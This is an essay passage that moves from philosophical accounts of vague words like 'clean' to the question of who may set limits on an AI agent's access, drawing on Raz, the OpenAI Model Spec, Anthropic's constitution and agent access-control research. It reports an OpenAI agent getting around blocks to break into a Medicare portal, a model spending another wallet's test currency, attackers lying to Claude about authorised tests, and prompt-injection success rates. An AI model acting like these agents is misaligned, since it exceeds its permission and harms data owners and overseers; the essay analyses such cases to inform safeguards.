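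Stewart Shapiro, in *Vagueness in Context* (2006), bases his account of borderline cases on the idea of a conversational score. A word's meaning and the facts together settle the clear cases. In a borderline case, a competent speaker may go either way without misusing the word. If one speaker gives a verdict and the others accept it, the verdict becomes part of the score and stays there until they remove it. But the speakers may not judge one thing clean while judging a barely different thing not clean.

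Suppose Ana and Ben look through a hundred photographs of the room, each slightly dustier than the one before, and have to agree on a verdict for each. They call the first one clean. The hundredth is filthy, so they have to switch at some point, say at the 58th. The 57th looks almost the same, so they now have to take back their verdict that it was clean, and probably their verdicts on several before it. If they then worked backwards from the hundredth, they might well switch at a different photograph. Neither switch would be a mistake, because nothing required them to switch at any particular photograph.

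On this account, speakers can decide what counts as clean, but only in borderline cases and only together, and they can change their minds later. Shapiro distinguishes these decisions from differences in purpose or comparison class. If Ana and Ben both had the party in mind and the dust made the room a borderline case, they could agree on either answer. On Saturday they have different purposes and don't agree, so neither answer goes on the record.

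If Ana had called an equally dusty kitchen clean on Friday, Ben could point to that and ask her to be consistent. She could then take back what she said about the kitchen, or reply that nobody was going to change a dressing in it. Her verdicts have to be consistent with each other, but she can still revise them.

### Interests that nobody announced

In *Shifting Sands*, Graff argues that the boundary can move without anyone giving a verdict. On her account, two slightly different things are "the same for present purposes" when telling them apart is more trouble than it is worth. Ben has no reason to wipe away the last few specks of dust before a party, but Ana may have a good reason to do so before the nurse opens her dressing. If the nurse cancels, the room may become clean even though nobody has touched the table or redefined "clean".

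Announcing her purpose would not give Ana a precise cut-off. Graff imagines that Smith, the man measuring out coffee, has an electronic diary, and that something becomes his purpose exactly when he types "I hereby intend to do such-and-such". It is then perfectly clear whether making coffee is one of his purposes, but not how many grains are enough. Similarly, if Ana writes "medical visit, 5 pm" on the kitchen calendar, there is no doubt about her purpose, but it is still unclear how much dust a medical visit allows.

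People can sometimes set the boundary for a word like "tall" by what they do. In another of Graff's examples, a teacher divides her class by height into two basketball teams, although the children's heights form a fairly smooth curve. She can then truly say that the tall pupils are in the A-league team, and she could have said the same if she had divided them at a slightly different point. But she couldn't make it true that the shortest child is tall by putting him in that team.

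Such a line is easier to maintain when nobody looks at it closely. Graff describes an art collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another, and who cuts a painted colour spectrum in half to hang a piece in each. The two cut edges are almost the same colour, but the collector can truly call one red and the other orange as long as their similarity isn't *salient*, that is, as long as nobody is actively considering it. Graff uses this case against the philosophers Hans Kamp and Scott Soames. On their accounts, once the speakers accept that one edge is orange, any sufficiently similar edge is orange too, even if it is in a different room and nobody has it in mind.

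Graff largely sets aside the question of whose interests count, but she does imagine joining a conversation about whether a car is expensive. We might not know whether the answer depends on the interests of one speaker, both speakers, or anyone who might buy the car, and we feel uncomfortable giving one person's interests special weight. She thinks this partly explains why people say things like "It depends on how you look at it". A neighbour whom Ana and Ben asked to judge the room might say the same, and the question could still be unsettled when the nurse arrives at five.

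### Stanley's objection

Accounts on which the boundary moves also offer an explanation of the sorites paradox. On these accounts, we can't find the cut-off between clean and not clean because it keeps moving as we go through the photographs. Stanley objects to both the contextualist version, on which the word's content changes along the series, and Graff's version, on which the content stays the same but the statement's truth can change with the time of evaluation.

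His argument against the contextualist version depends on sentences in which speakers leave words out. In "Ben likes me, and so does the nurse", the nurse has to like the same person that Ben likes, because "me" can't switch to somebody else in the unspoken part of the sentence. Now suppose Ana goes through the photographs saying, "If this one shows a clean room, then so does this one, and so does this one, and so does this one." She has said "clean" only once. If it depends on context in the way that "me" does, its content has to stay the same throughout, but her reasoning is as tempting as ever. So a change in content can't be what makes it tempting.

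In *How to understand contextualism about vagueness*, Raffman (2005) defended contextualism against Stanley. A contextualist can deny that vague words behave like "me", since some context-dependent words allow a shift when speakers leave words out. If I say that my flat is small and so is my suitcase, I am comparing the flat with other flats and the suitcase with other suitcases. A contextualist can also hold that the content of "clean" stays the same while the range of things it applies to changes. I think the suitcase example shows only that a comparison class can shift. All of Ana's photographs show the same kind of thing, so a contextualist still has to explain what shifts between them.

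The argument from missing words has less force against Graff, because she doesn't need the content of "clean" to change. But on her view the boundary must be able to move, and we can challenge this by supposing that Ana lays out all hundred photographs at once. Graff considered a similar worry in her original paper and replied that nobody can actively compare every neighbouring pair at the same time, so there is always somewhere for the boundary to be. Graff, who later published as Fara, answered Stanley directly in *Profiling interest relativity* (Fara 2008).

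Ana and Ben would still have their dispute if Stanley were right. They want to know which of two standards applies, and those standards are far apart, so they are not moving down a series in tiny steps.

### Two speakers who push in different directions

Philosophers have studied this kind of standoff most closely for the word "know". According to epistemic contextualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* describes as a recent and hotly debated position, what a sentence like "She knows that it is raining" expresses depends on the context of the person who says it. Suppose a sceptic using a very high standard says "You don't know", and her opponent, using an ordinary one, replies "Oh yes I do". If each speaker's standard applies only to that speaker's own words, both speak truly and they haven't contradicted each other, which is hard to believe of two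 people having an argument.

In "Single Scoreboard Semantics" (2004), Keith DeRose therefore looks for a way to give both speakers a single scoreboard. The options include a veto for either side, arbitration by a third party, a scoreboard that "explodes" when the speakers disagree, and a gap wherever their standards lead to different verdicts. Lewis's remark about rising standards suggests another rule, that the higher standard always applies. The table applies these rules to Ben's claim that the room is clean, first with the dusty table, which meets only the party standard, and then after someone has disinfected it so that it meets both.

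| Rule | Ben's claim, dusty table | Ben's claim, disinfected table |
|---|---|---|
| Each speaker has a separate standard | True, and so is Ana's denial | True |
| The higher standard wins | False | True |
| Either side may veto a change | Depends on which standard was in force before | True |
| A third party arbitrates | Depends on the arbitrator | True |
| The scoreboard explodes | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
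| Gap where the standards disagree | Neither true nor false | True |

If the higher standard always wins, anybody can win an argument by being fussy. A veto prevents this, but it favours whichever standard came first. Ben could block the medical standard if the flatmates had been discussing the party all morning, and Ana could block his if they had been discussing the nurse. If they hadn't been discussing either, each could veto the other's proposal and they would have no standard. Arbitration gives them a single answer, but the arbitrator still needs a reason to prefer one standard to the other.

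The exploding scoreboard is hard to accept because the room would not count as clean even once it was clean enough for both Ana and Ben. DeRose prefers the gap view, which avoids this. On Saturday, neither Ana nor Ben speaks truly, but "the room is clean" becomes true once the room meets both standards, and would be false if it met neither. The view still gives a stubborn speaker some power. Ana could stop Ben's claim from being true by insisting on the standards of an operating theatre, though this wouldn't make his claim false. The gap view also doesn't settle whether they have kept their house rule.

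A blog post, *Keith DeRose, on Single Scoreboard Semantics* (2023), summarises a criticism by Verena Gottschling that applies to both kinds of scoreboard. Separate scoreboards conflict with our impression that the speakers contradict each other, and a single one conflicts with our impression that each speaker uses their own standard. She concludes that we should be less confident that the speakers contradict each other. That seems right for "clean". Ana and Ben could agree that the room is clean enough for a party but not for a nurse. They would then no longer contradict each other about whether it is clean, but they would still disagree about whether Ben has to disinfect the table.

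### The person who judges the claim later

On all of these views, the standard comes from the conversation in which somebody makes the claim. John MacFarlane argues, again about "know", that it comes from the context of whoever assesses the claim. If we extend his view to "clean", the nurse can correctly call Ben's remark false at five o'clock, and a guest can correctly call the same remark true at eight. Ana and Ben are each right as assessed from their own context, but they still disagree because they are judging the same claim. With separate scoreboards, they would not contradict each other.

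If Ben comes to accept Ana's standard, he can still say on an ordinary contextualist view that his remark was true when he made it, but on MacFarlane's view he should take it back, because it was false by the standard he now uses. MacFarlane's view is fairly plausible for "know", since people who come to doubt what they claimed to know don't usually insist that they knew it at the time. It is less plausible for "clean". "I meant clean enough for a party" sounds like a good defence, so I doubt that the view extends to Ben's remark. Where it holds, no speaker can fix the standard that later people will use to judge a claim.

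### What a declaration settles

Suppose Ana and Ben agree to add to the house rule that "clean" means someone has vacuumed the floor and disinfected the table that day. The living room is then not clean under the rule, and Ben has to get a cloth before five. None of the accounts above rules this out, because nobody objects or uses a veto, and a dusty room is not a clear case that the word must cover. The agreement applies only to the rule, so Ben can still truthfully tell a friend on the phone that the room is clean. It settles their current dispute, though they may eventually argue about what counts as disinfecting a table.

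Ana and Ben have not shown that the standard is a good one. The nurse may bring sterile sheets and not care about the table, or may need far more than a quick wipe. Ana's risk of infection depends on the state of the room and how the nurse works, so writing a definition doesn't change it.

A rule also doesn't bind people just because they can correctly describe what it requires. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) give the example of a treehouse owned by a boy called Jacob, where one rule is that people must speak in rhyme. When the treehouse rules are salient in a conversation, someone can naturally say "Naftali ought to have spoken in rhyme" without supposing the rules have any real authority over Naftali. If Ana had written the new sentence by herself and stuck it on the fridge, it would be just as correct to say that Ben ought, under her rule, to disinfect the table. Ben could accept that and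 still ask why he should follow a rule he never agreed to.

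## Who is entitled to set the context for an AI system

Ben asked why he should follow a rule on a fridge note when he had never agreed to it. The same question could come up in the company with the sales agent. The agent will probably follow whatever limit its instructions contain, but the people whose records it opens may ask who had the right to set that limit.

Suppose the missing figures are in a file belonging to Dana, who works in the other team and is on holiday. The file holds her sales for the quarter and private notes about a period of sick leave. To set a context in which the agent may open the file, a person needs authority over the agent, so that it acts on their instructions, and over the file, so that they can grant access to it. The analyst has authority over the agent because the company gave it to her to use, but that doesn't give her any authority over Dana's notes.

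### The party that knows the task best

The analyst could argue that she should set the limit because she understands the report:

1. A limit should fit the reasons for and against the actions it governs.
2. The person who knows the task best can judge those reasons best.
3. Whoever can judge them best is entitled to set the limit.
4. The analyst knows the sales report best, so she is entitled to set the agent's limit.

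The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for claims like this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to his *normal justification thesis*, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them if they followed the first person's directives than if they worked things out alone. A patient who doesn't know which drugs interact will usually do better by following the pharmacist. The result can vary by person and subject. Raz suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even if most other people are.

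Raz was writing about people, and it is unclear whether reasons apply to a language model at all. But we can still ask whether the agent's actions better fit the reasons of the people involved when it follows the analyst's limit than when it uses its own judgment.

Raz's account also explains why the agent should not keep reconsidering the limit. He thinks a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it was based on, just as two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator should act on the decision instead of weighing it against their own views. He leaves room for an exception when the authority has clearly made a mistake. A clear mistake need not be a large one. If exactly one of thirty numbers being added has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly, while a total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until somebody redoes the sum. So the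 agent could query a threshold of 30 on a scale that ends at 1 without reconsidering how much intrusion a sales report justifies.

The analyst's argument may favour the agent instead of her. By Tuesday the agent has read more of the company's files than she has, and it may know better what the report needs. If knowing the task best gives someone the right to set the limit, the agent should set its own. Raz's test doesn't immediately support that conclusion, because judging well takes more than information. An agent that is trying to finish a report may underestimate how intrusive a shortcut is, and a limit that a less informed person set on Monday may lead to better conduct. But this reply depends on how agents behave, and it weakens as they become more reliable.

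In later work, Raz added that authority is justified only where getting the decision right matters more than making it oneself. So people may have reason to keep some decisions even if a machine would decide better. OpenAI takes a similar position in the latest version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides" what someone really wants.

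Someone can also know a task well without knowing the least intrusive way to do it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on keeping agents within their permissions, compares two plans for writing a report. One processes approved records locally, and the other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission requested for it, even though the report could be written with far fewer. The analyst might likewise say in good faith that the agent "needs" Dana's file, when somebody in Dana's team could send the figures instead.

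It is also doubtful that good judgment entitles someone to decide. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues against Raz that someone can be an excellent guide to what another person should do without having any standing to demand it. A financial adviser may know exactly what her neighbour should do with his savings, but she can't order him to do it. On Raz's test, the analyst has authority over Dana only if Dana would follow her own reasons better by letting the analyst decide who reads about her sick leave. The analyst's knowledge of sales reports gives us no reason to think she would.

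### The party that answers for the harm

The company could argue that it should set the limit because it will get the blame:

1. The company answers for the harm its agent causes.
2. It is unfair to hold a party answerable for a limit that it had no power to set.
3. A party that pays for the harm has a reason to set the limit carefully.
4. The company should therefore set the limit.

The appeal to fairness is strong, and it helps explain why a developer would want outer limits that its customers cannot change. But it shows only that the answerable party must be able to refuse. If the company can veto any context it considers too risky, it doesn't have to answer for a limit it opposed, so it doesn't also need the power to grant access to Dana's notes.

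The company has an incentive to avoid only the harm it expects to pay for, which can be much less than the harm it causes. Suppose that reading Dana's notes would do her 10 units of harm and save the company 3. If Dana were certain to find out and get full compensation, the company would leave the notes alone. If she has only a one-in-five chance of finding out, the company expects to pay 2, so it comes out ahead by reading them. The company may also control the access logs that Dana would need to find out.

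Liability can also make a company too strict with its own users. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave operators broad latitude, on the theory that overly restrictive operators would be less competitive. Competition may protect customers who can switch to another product, but it doesn't protect Dana, who didn't choose the agent and can't take her file to a competitor.

Even full compensation would not amount to permission. Someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking still lacks permission, even if they leave money for the petrol. The law can also require whoever declares the purpose to do so honestly, but that duty doesn't give the company a right to Dana's notes.

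### The person whose boundary is crossed

Dana can object to both the analyst and the company:

1. Dana has a right that other people not read her private notes.
2. Only Dana can waive this right.
3. A context that permits the agent to read the notes treats the right as if she had waived it.
4. Nobody may therefore set such a context without her consent.

The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes a model that used a stranger's test currency after reasoning that this was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no real-world value. If consent is what matters, the model needed the account holder's permission regardless of what the tokens were worth or how much harm using them would do.

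If everyone affected by an action had to consent to it, though, an agent could do very little. A sales report might show that Dana had a bad quarter and cost her a bonus, but she can't reasonably forbid the company to count its own sales. Her argument avoids this problem because it rests on a right over her notes, which is narrower than an interest in the outcome. Someone still has to decide where that right ends, and neither Dana nor the company is neutral about it.

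Requiring consent can also protect the wrong person. If investigators suspect that Dana deleted the sales figures herself, they can hardly let her decide whether anyone may look at the evidence. So the claim that only Dana can waive the right needs an exception, which someone other than Dana must apply.

Dana signed a contract allowing the company to inspect files "for business purposes", but that phrase is as vague as "incident". Dana may have thought it covered a search for stolen data, while the analyst takes it to cover a late report. If the company relies on her consent, someone still has to say which purpose she consented to, which is the original problem. She may also have signed only because she needed the job.

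### Limits that no private party may waive

If Dana's signature cannot protect her, a law might:

1. Some protections fail if people can waive them, because people agree under pressure or because the harm falls on others whom nobody asked.
2. Competing companies each have a reason to relax a limit that slows them down, even when they would all do better by keeping it.
3. A public authority can bind every company at once, and it answers to the affected people as well as to the customers.
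4. Public authorities should therefore set some limits that no private party can waive.

If every employer asks for the same broad consent, Dana's only way to refuse it is to stay out of work. A law against using employees' medical notes for sales reporting would protect her better than a right she can sign away. Raz's test gives this argument some support, because companies that want to respect privacy but fear being undercut may be better able to act on their own reasons if they all follow a common rule.

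The main objection is that a limit nobody can waive also binds people who have good reasons to waive it. A crude ban on medical data would stop a patient from having an agent read her medical notes and fill in an insurance form. Legislators know little about individual tasks and change their rules slowly. A government that wants the private files may also write itself an exception. These problems are less serious if public authorities set a few outer limits and leave the detailed contexts to other parties. Somebody still has to decide which authority's limits apply when Dana works in one country and the company stores her file in another.

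AI developers also set limits that their customers cannot waive. These limits can look like public rules because they bind every business and user that relies on the model. But the people affected by them did not elect the developer and usually cannot remove it, so the claim that it answers to them is much weaker.

### How OpenAI divides the power

The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI listed the levels below in the October 2025 version, where "developer" again means the operator.

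| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or system messages | Root rules and OpenAI's system messages |
| Developer | Operators, plus some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; operators can explicitly override the defaults |
| User | Users, plus some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; users can explicitly override the defaults |
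| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Explicit instructions from operators or users, or hints in the context |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own messages | They don't count as instructions unless a higher level gives them authority |

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz compared it with the older text and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the same order of authority, with OpenAI above operators and operators above users.

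The difference between user-level defaults and guidelines matters for context shopping because only guidelines can be overridden implicitly. A model asked to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, may infer from the context that the guideline against swearing doesn't apply. That inference is sensible for swearing, but if the limit on opening other people's files were also a guideline, the agent could treat an anxious email from the manager as a hint that the limit no longer applied. Requiring an explicit override prevents this inference, although the agent might still misread what someone explicitly said.

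In the October 2026 version, OpenAI moved the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the root level to the user level, which concerns people in Dana's position. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports that Claude Opus, a model he consulted, did not think it made a functional difference. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that the principle now comes with clearer guidance on authorisation. In principle, a user can now explicitly override a default that also protects people outside the conversation. Other root rules may still stop the model from exposing those people's private information, and Mowshowitz says the new version puts more emphasis on preventing such exposure.

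OpenAI gives more specific rules for agents that act on their own. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model must propose a definite scope, such as a budget of at most $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It may not exceed these limits even if doing so would serve the user's interests. This is close to the remedy of fixing the context beforehand, except that the agent drafts the context and the user approves it. An agent could therefore propose a generous budget, and a user who approves it without thinking has done little to limit the agent.

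Broad wording in a user's request doesn't remove the other limits. In another of Clubic's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service says that only bereaved travellers are exempt. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. According to Mowshowitz, the new version also bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or acting indirectly. Under this rule, the sales agent could not keep to its own limit of 0.3 and have a second agent open Dana's file.

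These rules describe OpenAI's goals. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges its current models do not yet fully follow the updated Spec.

### Defaults that operators and users can adjust

Anthropic's constitution for Claude also works in layers. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators adjust Claude's defaults within them, and users adjust the defaults further as far as the operator allows. An operator can restrict Claude to certain tasks, stop users from changing how Claude behaves, or give users more latitude, though never more than the operator has. A user can ask for blunt feedback or crude language, for example, unless the operator has ruled it out.

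Claude is supposed to apply more scrutiny to a request that unlocks a behaviour than to one that asks it to be more careful. It gives an operator the benefit of the doubt when an unusual instruction plausibly has a legitimate business reason, but less of it as the potential harm grows. No stated reason unlocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

The constitution also lets an operator divide authority among users. If the operator says one person is in charge of a project's design and another is in charge of its resources, Claude should take instructions about each matter from the person responsible for it. In the same way, the company could let the analyst decide what goes into the report and the head of security decide whether there has been an incident. This fits Raz's view that authority can vary by subject, and it stops the analyst from using her knowledge of one subject to claim control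 over another.

Anthropic gives users some protections against operators. For instance, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere. Dana is neither a user nor an operator. Under the constitution, Claude should consider the interests of people like her, but they can't give it instructions. If she had written "do not open" at the top of her file, Claude would treat those words as information about what she wants. The consent argument gives her refusal much more weight.

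### Supplying evidence and holding authority

Zhou and Zhang explain the difference between information and permission with an agent that has to send a report to a company's partner. The user has allowed it to send the report to the partner's contact person, and a trusted directory identifies her as Alice. The agent also retrieves a document containing an instruction to copy the report to Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task. The directory identifies a recipient the user has already permitted, but following the document's instruction would add a new one, which requires somebody with the authority to widen the permission.

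Greater accuracy would not give the directory that authority, because even a complete and correct list of employees only identifies people. Nor would the document gain authority if it were right about Bob's job or contained a good reason for including him, though a sensible agent might pass that reason on to the user.

Restricting the form of an answer doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains very little information, but a "yes" can still cause the workflow to send confidential material out of the organisation. The system needs to check whether that source is entitled to approve releases.

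A principal can give a source limited authority in advance. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a workflow lets an agent follow instructions from a manager's task list, but only for a limited set of actions. The list has this authority because someone with the power to grant it did so. Similarly, in OpenAI's hierarchy, a tool output or quoted document has no authority unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates some to it.

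In the sales example, the system logs can be excellent evidence that an intruder deleted the figures. But only the head of security can declare an incident, even if the agent that found the deletion has more information about it than she does.

Evidence has no authority, but it can still be a reason for an AI system to stop. Clubic describes a user who lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, the model should stop, because such a change is a common sign of fraud. Nobody with authority has withdrawn the permission, but the new details raise doubt about whether the user meant it to cover this kind of payment.

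Dana's refusal could have the same effect if the company made her consent a condition of opening her file. Her "no" would then mean that the condition was not met, even though she can't instruct the agent. This would let the company respect her claim without making her one of the agent's principals. But she would have this protection only if the company chose to write the condition or the law required it to.

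When an agent summarises its work, it can lose track of the difference between what a source said and what the agent concluded. Suppose an agent reports, "Security knows about the missing figures and access is fine." Security may have approved access, or it may only have received an email and the agent assumed the rest. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to its source and recording which decisions that source may influence. Anthropic's constitution likewise tells Claude to treat an approval relayed by an agent that couldn't grant it as a report that somebody gave approval, and to check that report if a mistake would have serious consequences.

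### When the user sets the context

A user often has a good claim to set the context for her own affairs. She knows what she wants, she bears many of the consequences, and the boundary the agent would cross is often her own. If she asks an agent to read her bank statements to plan a holiday, most of these reasons support letting her set the context. If the statements belong to her sister, some of them favor the sister instead.

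Zhou and Zhang define a task grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. A user therefore can't give an agent more authority than she has. They also distinguish being able to read a document from being allowed to send it to somebody else. If the analyst has a shared password that opens Dana's file, the agent may be able to use it, but having the password doesn't mean the analyst is allowed to read the file or have an agent read it for her.

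Even in her own affairs, a user may not know how much she has allowed. Somebody who tells an agent to pay a supplier's invoices up to a set limit without asking is probably picturing the usual invoice, but her rule also covers a fraudulent one for $4,900 if that is within the limit. The limit is precise, but she hasn't specified what counts as one of the supplier's invoices.

A standing permission also raises the question of whether an instruction someone gave last month should control what she does today. In an example from Clubic, a user has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. When she asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and then order it if she confirms. When she asks for cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't check, because her earlier request was about impulse orders. The earlier instruction can add a step when she changes her mind,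 but it doesn't stop her from doing so.

Asking users about every action would in theory give them more control, but they would soon stop reading the questions. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and asking again only for wider permissions or real ambiguity. They also want the agent to state what extra access it would get and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. A user may agree when asked "Allow access to complete the report?" but refuse when asked "Open Dana's private file, or leave three figures blank?"

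Some systems that Zhou and Zhang survey try to predict what a user would allow, using data about people's sharing preferences in different contexts. Prediction could spare users many interruptions, but a prediction is evidence about a decision the user hasn't made. A system that predicts correctly 95% of the time will make about ten mistakes in 200 requests. A mistaken refusal may delay the user by a few seconds, while a mistaken disclosure may be impossible to reverse. The system should therefore need more confidence to share something than to withhold it.

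The updated Model Spec treats predictions similarly. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model should help a user reflect without treating its forecast of her decision as one she has already made. In Infobae's example of comparing job offers, the model may assume that the user still wants predictable hours because she said so before, provided it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. This works well when the model is only giving advice, since she can correct the assumption before anything happens. But if an agent has already sent her salary history to an employer by the time she sees the assumption, she can no longer prevent the disclosure.

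Predicting consent is harder to defend when the information concerns somebody else. If a system learns that most employees let colleagues see their quarterly sales, it has evidence about whether Dana, one of the employees, would share hers, but almost none about whether she would share her medical notes. Even if the system confidently and correctly predicted that she would agree, nobody would have asked her.

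### How a system can know that a setter is entitled

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. The claim was plausible, because security firms do probe computer systems with their clients' permission, but it was false, and making it took the attackers no effort.

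A claim is useful evidence only if honest people are more likely to make it than dishonest ones. Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask for help with a security test is an attacker, and everyone says "this is an authorised test". The chance that an AI system is dealing with an attacker is still 1% after the claim is made. A more detailed story helps only if attackers find it harder to tell than honest people do, and a language model can help attackers write one.

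Verified-access programmes for cybersecurity work make the claim harder to fake. A company checks an applicant's identity or organisation before giving them access that it withholds from the general public. Suppose that 1% of applicants are attackers, and that 90% of honest applicants pass the check but only 5% of attackers do. Attackers then make up less than 0.06% of those who pass. These numbers are invented, but they show why a check can justify a looser limit when a bare statement cannot. The check would also turn away one honest applicant in ten, possibly including independent researchers who do careful work but have no employer to vouch for them.

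A verified security professional may have permission to test one client's network but no one else's, so passing the check doesn't establish that a particular test is permissible. To know that she may set the context for today's task, the system would also need evidence that the target's owner has agreed to testing, that the agreement covers this task, and that it is still in force. Without this evidence, verification protects the company running the programme against anonymous attackers better than it protects the target's owner.

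The same gap exists in ordinary products. OpenAI's 2025 Spec says that the application, not the model, sets the role attached to each message. A model can therefore tell that a message came through the operator's channel without trusting what the message says about itself. But the channel doesn't show whether the person using it had permission to write the message. An employee with access to the agent's settings could add instructions that the company never approved, and they would carry the company's authority.

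How much checking is reasonable depends on what the claim would unlock. Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude might tell a user more about maximum medication doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pretend to be doctors to get around its limits. Demanding a medical licence for every question about painkillers would be absurd. The sales agent has an easier job, because the company knows who works for it and can keep a list of who may declare an incident. The agent could then ignore a declaration from anyone not on the list, however convincing it sounds.

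### Whose permission covers Dana's file

These arguments are easier to combine if we allow different people to have standing over different actions. Write *J*(*a*) for the parties with standing over an action *a*, and θⱼ for the limit that party *j* sets on it. The action is permissible only if:

*s*(*a*) ≤ θⱼ for every party *j* in *J*(*a*)

The lowest limit then applies. Suppose the analyst would allow a score of 0.7, the company allows 0.3, and Dana allows no access to her notes, which is a limit of 0. The analyst cannot raise the company's limit, and even if the company allowed 0.8, it could not authorise reading the notes while Dana had standing over them and refused. *J*(*a*) includes only those with standing over the action, because including everyone with an interest in it would give them all a veto. Dana has standing over the reading of her notes, for example, but not over the company's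 addition of its sales figures.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about who belongs in *J*(*a*). Dana's file is awkward because opening it exposes both the company's figures and her notes. The company has a good claim to the figures but not to everything stored beside them. If a colleague on Dana's team already has proper access, they could copy out the three figures without showing the agent the rest. Otherwise the agent can leave the cells blank and explain why, and the analyst can ask Dana when she gets back.

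A user may also have legitimately learned something about a third person. In another example from the updated Spec, described by Clubic, a user who has told ChatGPT that his friend Leo recently stopped drinking asks for a birthday invitation. The model suggests ramen and mini-golf and doesn't mention Leo's sobriety. Leo hasn't consented to this use of the information, but it is hard to see why he would object, since the model uses it to plan something he can enjoy and doesn't reveal it to the guests. Requiring his consent to every use would rule out this kind of planning, but leaving every decision to the user would allow the invitation to disclose his sobriety.

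Dana's case is hardest if she may have deleted the figures. Her refusal can't be final then, so somebody else must be able to override it. The analyst and her manager are poor candidates because they want the report. The head of security would be a better choice, acting within legal limits and under a procedure that employees knew about beforehand. The head of security might let an investigator examine the record of who changed the sales figures and when. The investigator would then have no reason to read about Dana's sick leave.

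## How a fixed context is written down and enforced on the agent

Suppose the company has decided that the sales agent works under routine reporting with a limit of 0.3, that it may not open Dana's file, and that only the head of security may declare an incident. So far these decisions exist only in a document. To enforce them, the company can rely on the developer's training of the model to respect its scope. It can also put separate software between the agent and its tools to check every action, and count on penalties for the people responsible if the agent oversteps.

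| Means of enforcement | What it can secure | What it cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Fewer oversteps, including in what the agent writes and in cases no rule covers | That the model will stay in scope on any particular occasion |
| Checking each action with separate software | That no action outside the written policy runs, if every action passes through the check | That the policy is right, or that the actions it permits are harmless |
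| Sanctions on people afterwards | A reason for people to prevent and report breaches | That anyone will notice a breach, or that a penalty will undo it |

### What training achieves

The main advantage of training is that the model responds to meaning. It can detect that a summary misstates a document, and it can apply a limit to situations that no written rule covers. But training only changes how often a model oversteps. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) ran agents on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time. The rates were 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which have stronger built-in defences. An external check cut those two rates to 0.5% and 0.3%. All three models are now old, and newer ones may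 resist better, but a low rate still doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits.

Models also exceed their scope when nobody is attacking them. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent was blocked and "found a way around those blocks". OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The portal held only aggregated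 statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The agent could justify this by its existing purpose, since non-public figures would help with research on medical spending, just as Dana's file would help with the sales report. Neither the limited task nor the website's refusal stopped the agent. The case is weaker evidence about written limits, because the published accounts describe the agent's task without quoting any limits in its instructions. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a released model might have behaved better.

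In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An agent that usually stays in scope may be good enough for sorting photographs, but the company can't promise Dana that such an agent will leave her file alone. The coding-agent test described earlier suggests that stating the scope is still worthwhile. But the sentence on scope in that test worked for one agent on one set of tasks, and the next model may not respond to it in the same way.

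### Why each task gets its own policy

Software outside the model needs a written policy to compare actions with. The sales agent has one job, so the company could write its policy once, review it and leave it in place. A general assistant has no such job, and Tiffany and colleagues point out that the only purpose anyone can set for it in advance is to do what the user asks, which is too broad to constrain it. A standing limit would have to be loose enough for the most demanding legitimate request, and it would apply to every other request too.

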